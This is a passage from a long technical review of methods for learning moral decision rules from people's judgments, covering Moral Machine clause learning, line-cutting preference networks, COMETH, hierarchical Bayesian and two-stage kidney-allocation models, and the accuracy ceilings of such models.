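persons at least −1, adults at least −1, lawful at least −3 and young at least 0.

They present it as a policy drawn from the Moral Machine data, but their table of the steps uses verdicts from a policy they had invented earlier to demonstrate the method. Under that policy, "Spare legal adults and most children", the car spares the lawful side when the pedestrians are adults and the larger group when they are children. Its verdicts differ from those of the survey's majority in Cases 4, 6, 10 and 14, where the larger group of children is crossing illegally.

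The printed clause doesn't fit the invented policy either. The reverse of Case 1 has the values −1, 2, −1, −3, −4 and 0, which meet all the bounds. The clause therefore accepts sparing one woman who is crossing illegally rather than two men who are crossing legally, which the policy forbids. It accepts both actions in all eight cases with adults, so it doesn't capture the half of the policy that concerns adults crossing legally.

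Awad and colleagues write that the clause will never accept a negative example. According to lecture notes by Riddle (1999), that guarantee requires training data without errors and a true rule that the algorithm can express. The second condition fails here. In the four cases where children crossing illegally should be spared, the lawful difference is −3, so a single clause that accepts them must set its bound on that difference at −3 or lower, where lawfulness no longer excludes anything. The printed clause has the highest bounds that still accept every positive example, so any other single clause that accepts them all must also accept the reverse of Case 1.

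Two clauses are enough:

- young at least 1, or
- lawful at least −2 and young at least 0.

The general-to-specific search found three clauses for the invented policy, and deleting their conditions on sex leaves two. The first spares the larger group of children whatever the signal. The second spares the lawful side unless that means sparing fewer children. A policy with an exception may need a second clause, and an algorithm that can learn only one will loosen that clause's conditions until it covers the exception, even if the clause no longer expresses the general rule.

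### What clauses gain and what they cost

Awad and colleagues chose logical rules partly because weighted duties can't capture every relationship between duties, as the care robot illustrates. But weights are enough for their sixteen cases. A score with a single weight on lawfulness reproduces all the survey's verdicts. Adding a weight for the young that is four times as large reproduces the invented policy. The option that policy favors then leads by 3 in the cases with adults and by at least 1 in those with children.

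The better argument for clauses is that their decisions are easy to explain. A machine can report which clause it applied and which example cases led to that clause. The rule can also handle more than two options by comparing them in pairs. Suppose a car can continue into a woman crossing legally, swerve left into two men crossing illegally, or swerve right into two women crossing illegally. Under the learned clauses, either swerve is acceptable over continuing, and each swerve is acceptable over the other, so the two swerves are tied.

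The search's main weakness is that it fails when examples contradict each other. Cases 1 and 15 differ only in the direction of the car. If a slight reluctance to swerve had tipped the majority in one of them, the same row of numbers would have been both a positive and a negative example. No set of clauses can accept and reject the same row, so the search as written would never end. Find-S would finish, but it would return a wrong clause with no warning. In slides for the textbook *Machine Learning*, Mitchell (1997) lists the inability to detect inconsistent training data among the complaints about Find-S.

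Using only the majority's verdict on each case hides most of the disagreement before learning begins. A case that splits people 51 to 49 counts the same as one that splits them 95 to 5, so the resulting rule can't show where opinion is close. Awad and colleagues do not report how large the majorities were.

The method also depends on experts to choose the features. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that such choices are debatable and often biased, and can strongly affect the outcome. They suggest that citizens could help choose the features, with experts screening the results. They say they do not specifically defend using factors such as gender to guide policy. The sixteen cases leave out the duty to minimise intervention that their simpler examples include, so the learned rule can't reflect a preference for staying on course.

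### Learning which rule gives way

Adding a clause for every exception becomes unwieldy when exceptions are common. An alternative is to keep a few general rules and learn which one takes priority when they conflict. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) tests this on a simulated agent that may have to push someone off a bridge to reach a drowning person. The agent has one default rule to rescue people and another against pushing anyone. During 100 practice episodes, a "moral judge" corrects the agent whenever it follows the wrong rule. Afterwards, the agent puts the rescue first and can show that it has set aside the reason against pushing. The judge applies a ranking chosen in advance, so the test shows that an agent can learn a priority from corrections, but not whether people would endorse that priority.

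People's own exceptions are easier to study with a rule that almost everyone knows. In *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024; preprint 2022) asked when it is acceptable to cut in line. They recruited 407 people online and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant imagined a line at a deli, a bathroom or an airport security check, and answered yes or no to whether each of several reasons made it acceptable to cut. The 25 scenarios included a customer who has dropped his spoon, a diabetic who urgently needs sugar, and a traveller whose flight leaves in 20 minutes.

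No simple rule fits people's answers. Under the rule "never cut", every scenario would be unacceptable. Another rule would let people cut only if they don't want the main service, so the customer could cut to get a new spoon but not to buy a soda. The diabetic couldn't cut under that rule either, because the diabetic wants to buy something. Under either rule, people should agree about each scenario, but the share who said yes varied by degrees across scenarios.

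### Preference graphs for cutting in line

To represent such judgments, the researchers started from a conditional preference network, or CP-net. It consists of a diagram with arrows from each circumstance to the choices it affects, and a table of the preferred choice for each combination of circumstances. In their example, John never lets anyone cut in front of him at the airport, for security reasons. Elsewhere, he lets people cut if he is on time but not if he is late. The diagram has arrows from place and time to John's decision, and the table lists his answer for each of the four combinations.

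A standard CP-net cannot represent John's estimate of how cutting in line would affect other people. The researchers therefore added a middle layer for such evaluations and called the result an SEP-net, for scenario, evaluation and preference. The scenario affects the evaluations, which affect the verdict. The location can also affect the verdict directly, as when someone refuses at an airport without considering the consequences.

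To measure the evaluations, the researchers asked each participant to rate, on a scale from −50 to 50, how much better or worse off the person cutting would be, as well as the first, middle and last people in line and everyone in line together. They also asked what would happen if everyone in the same situation cut in line, and how likely the situation was on a given day. Answers about everyone cutting correlated most strongly with the verdict. The benefit to the person cutting had no detectable influence, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply add up gains and losses.

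The more readable version of the model, SEP-Table, makes a prediction like this:

1. For each scenario and question, it divides the answers in the training data into four ranges.
2. For each range, it records whether most of the people who gave such answers allowed the cut.
3. For a new person, it looks up that record for each of the six questions other than the one about the cutter's benefit, which gives six votes for or against.
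4. The majority of the six votes decides. If they are tied, the more common verdict at that location decides.

A second version, SEP-SVM, replaces the lookup with a support vector machine, a standard method for sorting cases into two classes. The researchers split the data into five parts and tested each model on one part after training it on the other four, until every part had served as the test. Their 2025 summary gives the average results:

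| Model | Held-out accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-Table | 78.7% | 22 ms |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 78.7% | 109 ms |
| SEP-SVM | 78.3% | 259 ms |
| Random forest | 76.5% | 303 ms |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 71.7% | 181,955 ms |
| Single support vector machine | 71.2% | 6,157 ms |

According to the summary's abstract, the model outperforms standard machine learning methods, but SEP-Table only ties with the best of them on accuracy. The researchers also ran the other methods on their default settings, so tuning might have put XGBoost ahead. Still, matching the accuracy of a far less readable model is a good result for an explicit rule such as a table of votes.

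The published precision and recall imply that participants allowed about 42% of the cuts, so always predicting "no" would be right about 58% of the time. Predicting the majority's answer in each scenario, without using the evaluations, would be a harder baseline to beat. The comparison doesn't include it, so it is unclear how much of the 78.7% comes from knowing a person's evaluations and how much from knowing the scenario. Using SEP-Table also requires asking each new person six evaluation questions before predicting whether they would allow the cut. Each prediction is easy to follow, but the full model has about 600 entries, one for every combination of 25 scenarios, six questions and four ranges.

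### Contexts learned from blame and support

The SEP-net's designers decided which circumstances might matter. COMETH, the system from the last section that judges short moral scenarios, instead tries to learn which circumstances matter from people's judgments. It uses fifty scenarios for each of six kinds of action: euthanasia, killing to protect someone, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing and illegal protest. For each action, COMETH sorts the scenarios into *contexts*, which are groups of scenarios that received similar mixtures of blame, neutrality and support.

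COMETH considers the scenarios one at a time. It compares the shares of answers in a new scenario, *p*, with the average shares in each existing context, *q*, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

*D* = sum over the three answers of *p* × ln(*p* / *q*).

The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and grows the more they differ. A scenario joins the context with the smallest divergence if that divergence is below 0.12; otherwise it starts a new context. COMETH also merges contexts that have become nearly the same. In the scenario of the farmer who shoots a stranger near his barn, the shares are 17.6% blame, 23.5% neutral and 58.8% support. The average shares in its context are 8.1%, 33.2% and 58.7%, so the divergence is about 0.056, which is below the 0.12 limit.

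About 17 people judged each scenario, since Morlat and colleagues divided their 101 participants into six groups and the farmer's percentages correspond to 3, 4 and 10 people out of 17. With so few judgments, chance would push a scenario's divergence past the 0.12 threshold about one time in eight, even if the scenario truly belonged to the context. Morlat and colleagues chose that threshold using simulated scenarios with 1,000 judgments each, where chance matters much less. Some of the four to six contexts that COMETH found for each action may therefore result from which participants happened to judge each scenario.

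A language model then proposes five features for each context and marks which scenarios have them. COMETH uses the weighted features to assign a scenario to a context, and predicts the most common judgment in that context. The language model's marks aren't always reliable. In one scenario, a father steals food to feed his starving children. The model marked it as having the features "From neighbors", "Fruit from stall" and "Snacks from cafeteria", although the scenario doesn't mention where the food came from.

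Morlat and colleagues tested the predictions on scenarios they hadn't used to fit the weights. However, the language model seems to have had all the scenarios as input when it generated the features, so the measured accuracy could be higher than it would be on entirely new scenarios.

The headline comparison, about 60% for COMETH against about 30% for language models asked directly, also needs unpacking. The detailed tables give the language models an average of about 44%. They fall to about 30% only after subtracting the share of replies in which a model failed to answer "Support", "Blame" or "Neutral" as instructed. The two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, often failed in this way. The largest, Qwen3-Next-80B, never did, so it allows a cleaner comparison. These are its averages over the different prompts:

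| Action | Qwen asked directly | COMETH using Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 44% | 31% |
| All six | 45% | 59% |

COMETH improves the average by 14 percentage points, well short of doubling it, and does worse than Qwen alone on half of the actions. Most of its gains come from actions where Qwen's own judgments differ most from people's, above all euthanasia. For both kinds of lying, the learned contexts predict the majority's judgment about as well as guessing at random among three answers.

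## Learning the rule that one person uses

Most of the rules so far describe a whole population, whose members may disagree a great deal. Predicting one person's choices requires a rule fitted to that person, but a Moral Machine session has only 13 dilemmas. Kim and colleagues describe each side of a dilemma by 18 shared features, so fitting a personal rule in their model means learning 18 weights from 13 answers.

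### More weights than answers

With so few answers, many sets of weights fit equally well. Someone who spares a girl over an elderly man may care about youth, sex or both, and the rest of the session may not show which. The weights can also grow without limit. If a person spares the young in both dilemmas on age, and nothing else in the session conflicts with that preference, raising the weight for youth always makes both answers more probable. The search therefore never settles on a value.

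Some researchers deal with the shortage of data by changing what they fit. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats each country as one voter and fits 24 weights to its pooled answers. It covers 137 countries, after dropping those with fewer than 1,000 complete dilemmas or with a model that did worse than guessing. Pooling solves the shortage, but a country's average weights may not be those of anyone who lives there. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) instead screens out bots and keeps only people who gave between 100 and 500 answers. A hundred answers takes about eight sessions, so these people are unusually keen.

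### Borrowing from the group

Kim and colleagues keep the ordinary respondents and fill the gaps in each person's answers with information from everyone else's. Their model is *Bayesian*, which means that it starts from a prior (a statement of how plausible each set of weights is before the person answers) and updates it with the answers. It is also *hierarchical*, because the prior for each person comes from a group that the model learns at the same time:

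personal weights ~ Normal(group averages, covariances).

Under this formula, people's weights follow a bell curve centered on the group averages. The covariances measure how widely people differ on each weight and which weights tend to be high or low together.

One answer shifts the estimate of a person's weight more when the group disagrees more, because an unusual answer is then more likely to reflect a real preference than a slip. Suppose the average weight for sparing a child over an adult is 1.0, which gives a 73% chance of sparing the child, and a new respondent spares the adult. If weights in the group have a standard deviation of 0.5, the most plausible weight for this person falls only to 0.83, and the predicted chance of sparing the next child falls to 70%. If the standard deviation is 2, the weight falls to −0.51 and the chance to 38%.

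The covariances let answers about one feature help estimate the weight for another. Kim and colleagues expect cultures that value infancy highly to value pregnancy highly too. Suppose both weights average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and their correlation is 0.8. If a respondent's answers put their weight for babies at 2.0, the best guess of their weight for pregnant women is 1.8, even if none of their dilemmas included a pregnant woman.

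To illustrate the model, Kim and colleagues fitted it to 1,287 answers from 99 Danish respondents. They had to estimate 18 weights for each person, 18 group averages, and 171 variances and covariances, a total of 1,971 unknowns. The calculation works only because the priors rule out most combinations of values as implausible. The results therefore depend on the priors more than they would with more data.

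### Predicting the last five answers

Kim and colleagues also examined personal weights in the small-sample test that showed the benefit of shared features. They drew samples of up to 128 people from 10,000 respondents who had finished at least one session, and compared how well four models predicted each person's last five answers from their first eight.

| Model | What has a weight | Whose weights |
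|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | each character or circumstance | one set for everyone |
| Benchmark 2 | each shared feature | one set for everyone |
| Benchmark 3 | each shared feature | one set per person, learned from that person alone |
| Hierarchical model | each shared feature | one set per person, tied to the group |

Benchmark 3 did not improve as the samples grew because it doesn't use other people's answers. The other three models improved, and the hierarchical model was the most accurate. Kim and colleagues plot the accuracies but don't give exact values. They attribute the hierarchical model's lead over Benchmark 2 to personal weights, but Benchmark 2 also lacks the covariances, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personal weights.

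The link with response times described in the first section also depends on the personal weights. Kim and colleagues suggest using this link in reverse, treating a quick answer as evidence of a large difference in value, so that the model could learn from fewer answers. In a later study of choices between kidney patients, described below, a model that used response times predicted people's choices no better than logistic regression, which ignored them. However, that study had hundreds of answers per person, so the extra information was less necessary.

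### Whether a bell curve fits

A normal distribution puts only about one person in 370 more than three standard deviations from the average, so the model gives extreme convictions a very low probability and pulls the weights of people who hold them towards the group. Sivill (2019) argues in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* that Kim and colleagues seem to have chosen their priors for convenience, and that there is little evidence about how moral values are distributed.

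Sivill refitted the model to the driving simulator data of Faulhaber and colleagues, in which 201 people each completed 24 test scenarios. The model had only six features, such as elderly, kneeling and self-preservation, so each person gave more answers than the model had weights. It predicted 82% of held-out choices and beat both a version without the hierarchy and one that weighted every feature equally.

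Accuracy rose when Sivill loosened the model's assumption that people agree closely, by using a long-tailed prior (the half-Cauchy) for how much they differ. It also rose when the prior no longer favoured weak correlations between values. Sivill then replaced the normal distribution with a Student's t distribution, which puts about one person in 33, instead of one in 370, more than three units of scale from the centre. Combining this with the half-Cauchy gave the best result on any single split of the data, but the half-Cauchy alone gave steadier results.

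Using people's own statements of principle produced the largest gain. After driving, participants had rated statements such as "Protecting oneself should have priority over protecting others" from one to seven. Sivill moved the centre of each person's prior halfway from the group average towards their own ratings, and accuracy reached 85.5%, though it varied a lot between splits. Sivill takes this as a sign that people balance outcomes against deontological principles. A simpler reading is that people can partly report their own weights. Some may also have adjusted their ratings to match the choices they had just made.

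Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, tested the bell curve directly, but on simulated people only. They gave each simulated person a set of weights, drawn either from a normal distribution or from one of five skewed distributions with the same averages and covariances. These people then answered thirteen Moral Machine dilemmas by the logistic choice rule. The researchers compared three ways of predicting their answers:

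- a hierarchical model that knew the true averages and covariances but assumed a normal distribution,
- a model that fitted each person's weights from that person's answers alone, and
- a neural network trained on up to 2,000 other people, with no information about the person whose answers it was predicting.

When the weights were skewed, the network beat the hierarchical model. The hierarchical model beat the purely individual one in every case, so even a somewhat wrong prior was better than none. Training the network further on eight of a person's own answers made no significant difference.

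These results show that assuming the wrong distribution can reduce accuracy, but they don't show that real people's weights are skewed. The simulated people all decided by adding up weighted features, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when people decide in some other way. Sivill's changes keep the weighted sum, so in both studies individuals differ in how much they value each feature but not in how they combine them.

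### What people say they do

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty members of the American public to find out how people combine features. Each participant imagined advising a hospital on who should get a scarce kidney, then explained their choice in each of three pairs of patients. The profiles listed the years of life a patient would gain, their dependents, obesity level, weekly work hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

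Many participants described shortcuts that a plain weighted sum can't represent:

| Shortcut | Example from the interviews | What a weighted sum does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | having one dependent counts the same as having two | the second dependent adds as much as the first |
| Ignoring small differences | two more years on the waiting list don't matter | every year counts |
| Deciding on one feature | years of life gained settles a hard case | every feature with a weight contributes |
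| Tallying | three points in one patient's favour beat two in the other's | the size of each difference matters |
| Context | dependents matter only if they are young | each weight stays fixed |

Ten of the twenty participants applied a threshold to a feature or transformed it in some other way before using it, often for moral reasons. The participant who considered only whether a patient had dependents said that the suffering was enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. Others counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

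People also mixed methods. One participant gave one patient three points for having more dependents, more years to gain and a normal weight, and gave the other patient two points for work hours and waiting time. The participant then said that dependents and years of life mattered more, which turns the tally into a weighted score. When the interviewers showed five possible strategies, many participants chose assigning weights as the closest to their own, but they could say only which features mattered more, not how much more.

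Four participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant. One first dismissed work hours, then began using them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that a person's first few choices may not reflect the preferences they settle on. A model that learns from the first eight answers of a session may therefore learn preferences that the person later abandons.

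The interviews show that people describe their decisions in these terms, but not that they decide this way. Participants may have come up with their reasons afterwards, and three choices are too few to check those reasons against. Keswani and colleagues also picked two of the three pairs because people in an earlier study had found them hard and changed their answers, so shortcuts for breaking a deadlock may be rarer in easier cases.

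### Editing the features, then comparing totals

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that can learn some of these shortcuts from choices. It works in two stages:

1. An *editing function* for each feature turns its value into a score. For dependents it might give 0 for none, 1 for one and 1 for two, which is a threshold. It could also rise steadily, flatten out or stay at zero.
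2. The model adds up each patient's scores and compares the totals, for example with the logistic choice rule.

A weighted score is the special case in which every editing function is a straight line. The two-stage model learns the shape of each function from the data, provided the function never switches between rising and falling. In the version for real participants, one feature can also serve as context, with separate editing functions for each of its values. For example, years of life can then matter only for patients without dependents.

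Cousins and colleagues derive this form from five axioms about choices between two options:

- *Complementarity.* The order of the options makes no difference, so if a person picks A over B 70% of the time, they pick B over A 30% of the time.
- *Weak transitivity.* The chance of picking A over B and the chance of picking B over C together determine the chance of picking A over C.
- *Codomain span.* For any option and any probability between 0 and 1, there is some possible alternative against which the person would pick the option with that probability.
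- *Noninteractive compositionality.* The effects of changing two features separately determine the effect of changing both.
- *Conditionally interactive compositionality.* The same holds, but only for changes that leave the context features alone.

Complementarity, weak transitivity and codomain span together imply that every option has a single score and that choices depend only on the difference between scores, through an S-shaped curve. With the logistic curve, someone who picks A over B 73% of the time scores A 1.0 higher than B. If they also pick B over C 73% of the time, they score A 2.0 higher than C and must pick A over C 88% of the time. Adding noninteractive compositionality splits the score into one editing function per feature. The conditional version instead gives separate functions for each context.

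The axioms are weaker than those of classical choice theory, but people can still break them. One interviewee of Keswani and colleagues looked first at years of life, and at dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years, and there are three patients:

| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
| B | 17 | 1 |
| C | 14 | 2 |

A and B are close in years, so B wins on dependents, and C beats B in the same way. But A and C are six years apart, so A beats C. No set of scores can put B above A, C above B and A above C. The two-stage model can't learn this rule because it edits each patient's years separately, while the rule depends on the gap between two patients. So the model covers thresholds on a value but not on a difference, although the interviews contain both.

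Taken literally, codomain span also fails in the kidney data, because four features with three levels each allow only 81 possible patients, too few to produce every probability between 0 and 1. The derivation is better read as a motivation for the model than as a proof that it fits these choices. Cousins and colleagues say the axioms characterise an ideal decision process, which people's actual choices may depart from.

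### A simulated decision-maker

To see whether the model can recover a known rule, Cousins and colleagues simulated five decision-makers, each making 1,000 choices. One of them, DM1, gives a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to each patient with any dependents, and a point to each patient who has waited more than six years. It then adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the difference in points and picks whichever patient is ahead.

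Suppose patient A would gain 12 years, has three dependents and has waited two years. Patient B would gain eight years, has one dependent and has waited five years. A has two points and B has one, and the noise leaves A ahead 84% of the time. Changing one fact at a time gives:

| Change | A's points | B's points | Chance that DM1 picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 84% |
| A has one dependent instead of three | 2 | 1 | 84% |
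| B has no dependents | 2 | 0 | 98% |
| B has waited seven years | 2 | 2 | 50% |

A weighted score would reduce A's lead if A had two fewer dependents, but that change makes no difference to DM1's choice. It would also treat an increase in waiting time from five years to seven like an increase from two to four, although only the first crosses DM1's threshold.

The two-stage model found the jump at the first dependent and the jump after six years, and predicted 76% of DM1's held-out choices. Logistic regression predicted 74%, and a decision tree, which splits cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, predicted 68%. The two-point lead over logistic regression is more meaningful than it looks, because noise in DM1's choices limits how accurate any model can be. If two thirds of patients have dependents, 40% have waited more than six years and no two patients tie on years gained, even a model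 using the exact rule would be right only about 80% of the time.

The model can't represent one part of DM1's rule. DM1 gives the same point for gaining more years whether the lead is one year or twenty, and a model that scores each patient separately can't reproduce that. Suppose a patient who would gain 10 years scores one point more than a patient who would gain 5, and a patient who would gain 15 scores one point more than the patient who would gain 10. The patient who would gain 15 then leads the patient who would gain 5 by two points, where DM1's rule gives a lead of one. In the simulations, the model beat logistic regression and a neural network on every decision-maker except DM5, which simply counts how many features favour each patient. The same limitation probably explains that exception.

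Two of the other simulated decision-makers rank features in strict priority and use later features only to break ties. The two-stage model can imitate them by giving the top feature a score larger than all the lower features' scores combined. However, *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out that high weights alone do not guarantee that a priority will act as a firm constraint.

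### What equal accuracy leaves open

The real choices came from two earlier studies, in which 15 and 40 participants judged 60 pairs of kidney patients a day for ten days. After removing repeated pairs and sessions with failed attention checks, Cousins and colleagues had about 383 answers per person in Study One and 330 in Study Two, roughly 25 to 30 times as many as in a Moral Machine session. They fitted every model separately to each person, using 70% of the answers for training and 30% for testing, and averaged the results.

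| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Drift diffusion (uses response times) | 0.89 | 0.88 | not tested |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

On the real data, the two-stage model and logistic regression perform almost equally well. The difference of 0.01 in Study Two is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.05 between participants.

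Logistic regression can predict almost all of a person's choices while misdescribing how they decide, so accurate predictions don't show that people add up weighted features. In Study One, for example, the number of dependents was zero, one or two. Someone who treats one and two alike scores the three values 0, 1 and 1, while a straight line through the same end points gives 0, 0.5 and 1. The line is wrong only about the middle value, and that error changes the predicted choice only when the other features leave the patients nearly tied.

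It also does not show that people edit features and then compare totals. The two-stage model includes the weighted score as a special case, so with enough data it should predict about as well as that score, even for someone who uses no shortcuts. In that case, the bends in its curves could be noise. For one participant in Study One, the model learned that the step from no dependents to one mattered much more than the step from one to two, and that years of life mattered only for patients with no dependents. It predicted 78% of this person's choices, compared with 76% for logistic regression, but both figures varied by four or five points between random splits of the data. The curves are a plausible account of how this participant decides, but the difference in accuracy is little evidence for them over straight lines.

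The result supports the view that researchers can allow for thresholds and context without losing accuracy or readability. The simulations also show that the model can find such rules when they exist. To find out whether a given person uses them, researchers would need to ask questions for which the two models predict different answers, such as a choice between a patient with two dependents and a slightly healthier patient with one. The person could also look at their own curves and say whether they recognise them. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that their model still needs studies with users.

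Hundreds of answers per person may not always be necessary. In the simulations, the two-stage model reached high accuracy with fewer training answers than its rivals. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that simple models fitted to 20 of a person's kidney choices predicted that person's other choices substantially better than language models given the same 20 examples. In the stricter version of the task, the examples raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 58% to 64% and left the older Gemini 1.5 Pro at 64%.

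### From kidneys back to trolleys

Choosing which of two patients gets a kidney resembles a trolley dilemma in that there are two options and a life is at stake. But the person choosing gives out a benefit and kills nobody, and the choice involves no equivalent of swerving or of a pedestrian crossing on red. Most kidney features are also amounts, such as years or drinks per day, which suit thresholds, while the Moral Machine mostly varies what kind of person is in danger. People may well use shortcuts in both settings, but the kidney results can't establish that they use the same ones.

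No published study seems to have tested the two-stage model, or one like it, on individual people's trolley choices. The simulator study by Sütfeld and colleagues is relevant to transitivity because it compared a single scale of value with a separate weight for every pair of obstacles. But each participant made only nine choices per condition, so the researchers pooled everyone's choices, and the pooled result provides little evidence about any one driver's rule.

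*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* offers better evidence on individuals. Each participant repeatedly faced its dilemma about civilians and soldiers, and could sacrifice some of the civilians to save more soldiers without saving as many as possible (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023, *Reply to Greene*). Many people chose such compromises. Their judgments also satisfied the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, a consistency test that rules out cycles like the one among the three kidney patients. This suggests that in at least one trolley-like dilemma, many people trade values off consistently and don't follow a strict priority. But the dilemma varied little besides the numbers of lives, so people had few features to simplify or ignore.

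In *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023) scored individual Moral Machine respondents against simple rules that the researchers wrote themselves. For each of 51,122 people who had answered all thirteen dilemmas, they calculated the share of choices that clearly fitted each of six principles. These included saving the most lives regardless of species, saving the most human lives, saving the most years of life, and sparing pedestrians who cross legally. To calculate years of life, they assumed that children are 10, adults 35 and elderly people 60, and that everyone lives to 85. Sparing a girl over an elderly woman therefore saves 75 years instead of 25, which fits the years-of-life principle, while the two principles about numbers of lives favour neither choice.

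These profiles need no fitting, so thirteen answers are enough to calculate them. But a single choice often fits several principles. Someone who saves three children over one adult may be counting lives, human lives or years of life, and we can't tell which from a high score on all three. Kuilman and colleagues did not use the profiles to predict further answers, and they warn that their results depend heavily on how they formulated the principles.

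The respondents with 100 to 500 Moral Machine answers would allow a more direct test. A side can have up to five people, so a rule such as "any child counts the same as several" differs more from a straight line than a threshold on two dependents does. But in most of the survey's dilemmas, the rule and the straight line would favour the same side. This happens in the dilemmas on age, for example, because one side is younger throughout and the groups are equal in size. The cases that separate the two would come mainly from the random dilemma and the two on number, which make up at most three of the thirteen in a session. Someone with 100 answers would have faced about 23 of these, and many would not involve children.

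## How accurately the rules predict judgments

When people disagree about a dilemma, a rule that uses only the dilemma's features can do no better than predict the majority's choice. If a share *p* of people would spare the left side, the rule's accuracy on that dilemma is at most the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. The maximum accuracy for a whole survey is the average of these values, weighted by the number of people who answered each dilemma.

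### A ceiling from a lookup table

Agrawal and colleagues estimated the ceiling for their 15.2 million decisions with a lookup table. For each dilemma, the table records how often respondents chose each side and predicts the more popular one. It was right about 80.4% of the decisions, with an AUC of 0.890. Guessing is right 50% of the time, so the share of the available distance that a model covers is

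(accuracy − 50) / (80.4 − 50).

The combined score, at 75.6%, covers 25.6 / 30.4, or 84%. The final rule set, at 76.8%, covers 26.8 / 30.4, or 88%.

Both shares are probably too low, because 80.4% is too high a ceiling. Agrawal and colleagues tested the other models on dilemmas left out of the fitting, but the lookup table predicts the very answers it contains. If only one person has answered a dilemma, the table is always right about it. Suppose opinion on a dilemma is evenly split, so that no rule could do better than 50%. Chance will still tend to give one side a majority among the people who happened to answer, and the table will look better than it should:

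| Answers to the dilemma | Average accuracy of the lookup table | True ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | 62% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 50% |

The problem is much smaller when opinion is lopsided. If 80% of people would spare one side, ten answers are enough to bring the table's average accuracy down to 80.1%. The error in the 80.4% therefore depends on how many dilemmas were both closely split and rarely answered. Agrawal and colleagues mention that the number of answers varied widely between dilemmas, but they don't say how many dilemmas had only a few.

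The true ceiling can't be much below 76.8%, though, because the neural network and the final rule set both reach that accuracy on unseen dilemmas. If the ceiling is between 76.8% and 80.4%, the combined score covers 84% to 96% of the distance to it, and the final rule set covers 88% to 100%.

The duties-only model, which uses just the car's direction and the signals, already predicts judgments with 63.0% accuracy. The final rule set closes 79% of the gap between that model's accuracy and the lookup table's.

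The ceiling does not apply to a rule fitted to one person. Someone who always decides the same way is fully predictable, however unusual their views, so personal rules could in principle exceed it.

### What millions of answers do to the usual tests

The final rule set has 211 weights and the combined score has 22. Researchers usually decide whether extra terms are worth including by using significance tests or the AIC, which penalises a model for each adjustable number, but neither is much help with a dataset this large.

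In a dataset this large, almost any term is statistically significant, even if its effect is trivial. If 1,000 decisions are split evenly between two conditions, the share of people sparing one side has to differ by about 6 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. With 15.2 million decisions, a difference of about 0.05 points is enough.

The formula for the AIC is

AIC = 2 × (number of adjustable weights) − 2 × ln(likelihood),

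where the likelihood is the probability that the model gives to all the observed choices together. Agrawal and colleagues report it per decision. Guessing would score 1.386, the combined score gets 1.052, and the neural network gets 0.999. The network has about 3,000 more adjustable numbers than the combined score, but spread over 15.2 million decisions, the penalty for them is only about 0.0004. Even spread over just the held-out fifth, it would be 0.002, far less than the network's lead of 0.053. With 1,000 decisions, the same penalty would be 6, and the network would lose however well it fitted.

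With 15 million decisions, the AIC measures little more than fit. Adding a weight lowers the AIC if the total log-likelihood rises by more than 1, which requires only a tiny average improvement per decision.

Testing on held-out dilemmas guards against fitting noise, but it doesn't determine how complex a rule should be. With about three million test decisions, chance moves a model's accuracy by only a few hundredths of a percentage point, so the gain from 75.6% to 76.8% is almost certainly real. The larger model makes twelve more correct predictions per thousand but uses 189 more weights, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what the rule is for.

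### A small transformer and its circuit

In 2026, Goel and colleagues published a different kind of readable model, a transformer neural network small enough to analyze part by part, with about 104,000 parameters.

Each side of a dilemma becomes 23 tokens, one for each character type or circumstance. Each token is a list of 64 numbers: 32 for the character, 16 for how many there are, and 16 for which side they are on. An extra token gathers information from the others through two layers, each with two attention heads (parts of the network that determine how strongly tokens influence one another). A small final network turns this extra token into a score, which the logistic curve converts to a probability.

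Swapping the left and right sides of a dilemma should reverse the prediction, but the trained network did not always do this. Goel and colleagues therefore run each dilemma in both orders and average the results. A weighted score reverses automatically because it depends only on the difference between the sides.

The network correctly predicted 77.1% of held-out decisions. A version with half as many numbers per token reached 76.5%, and two larger versions reached 77.3% and 77.5%. Increasing the network's size improved accuracy only slightly, as one would expect if disagreement between respondents prevents any model from doing much better.

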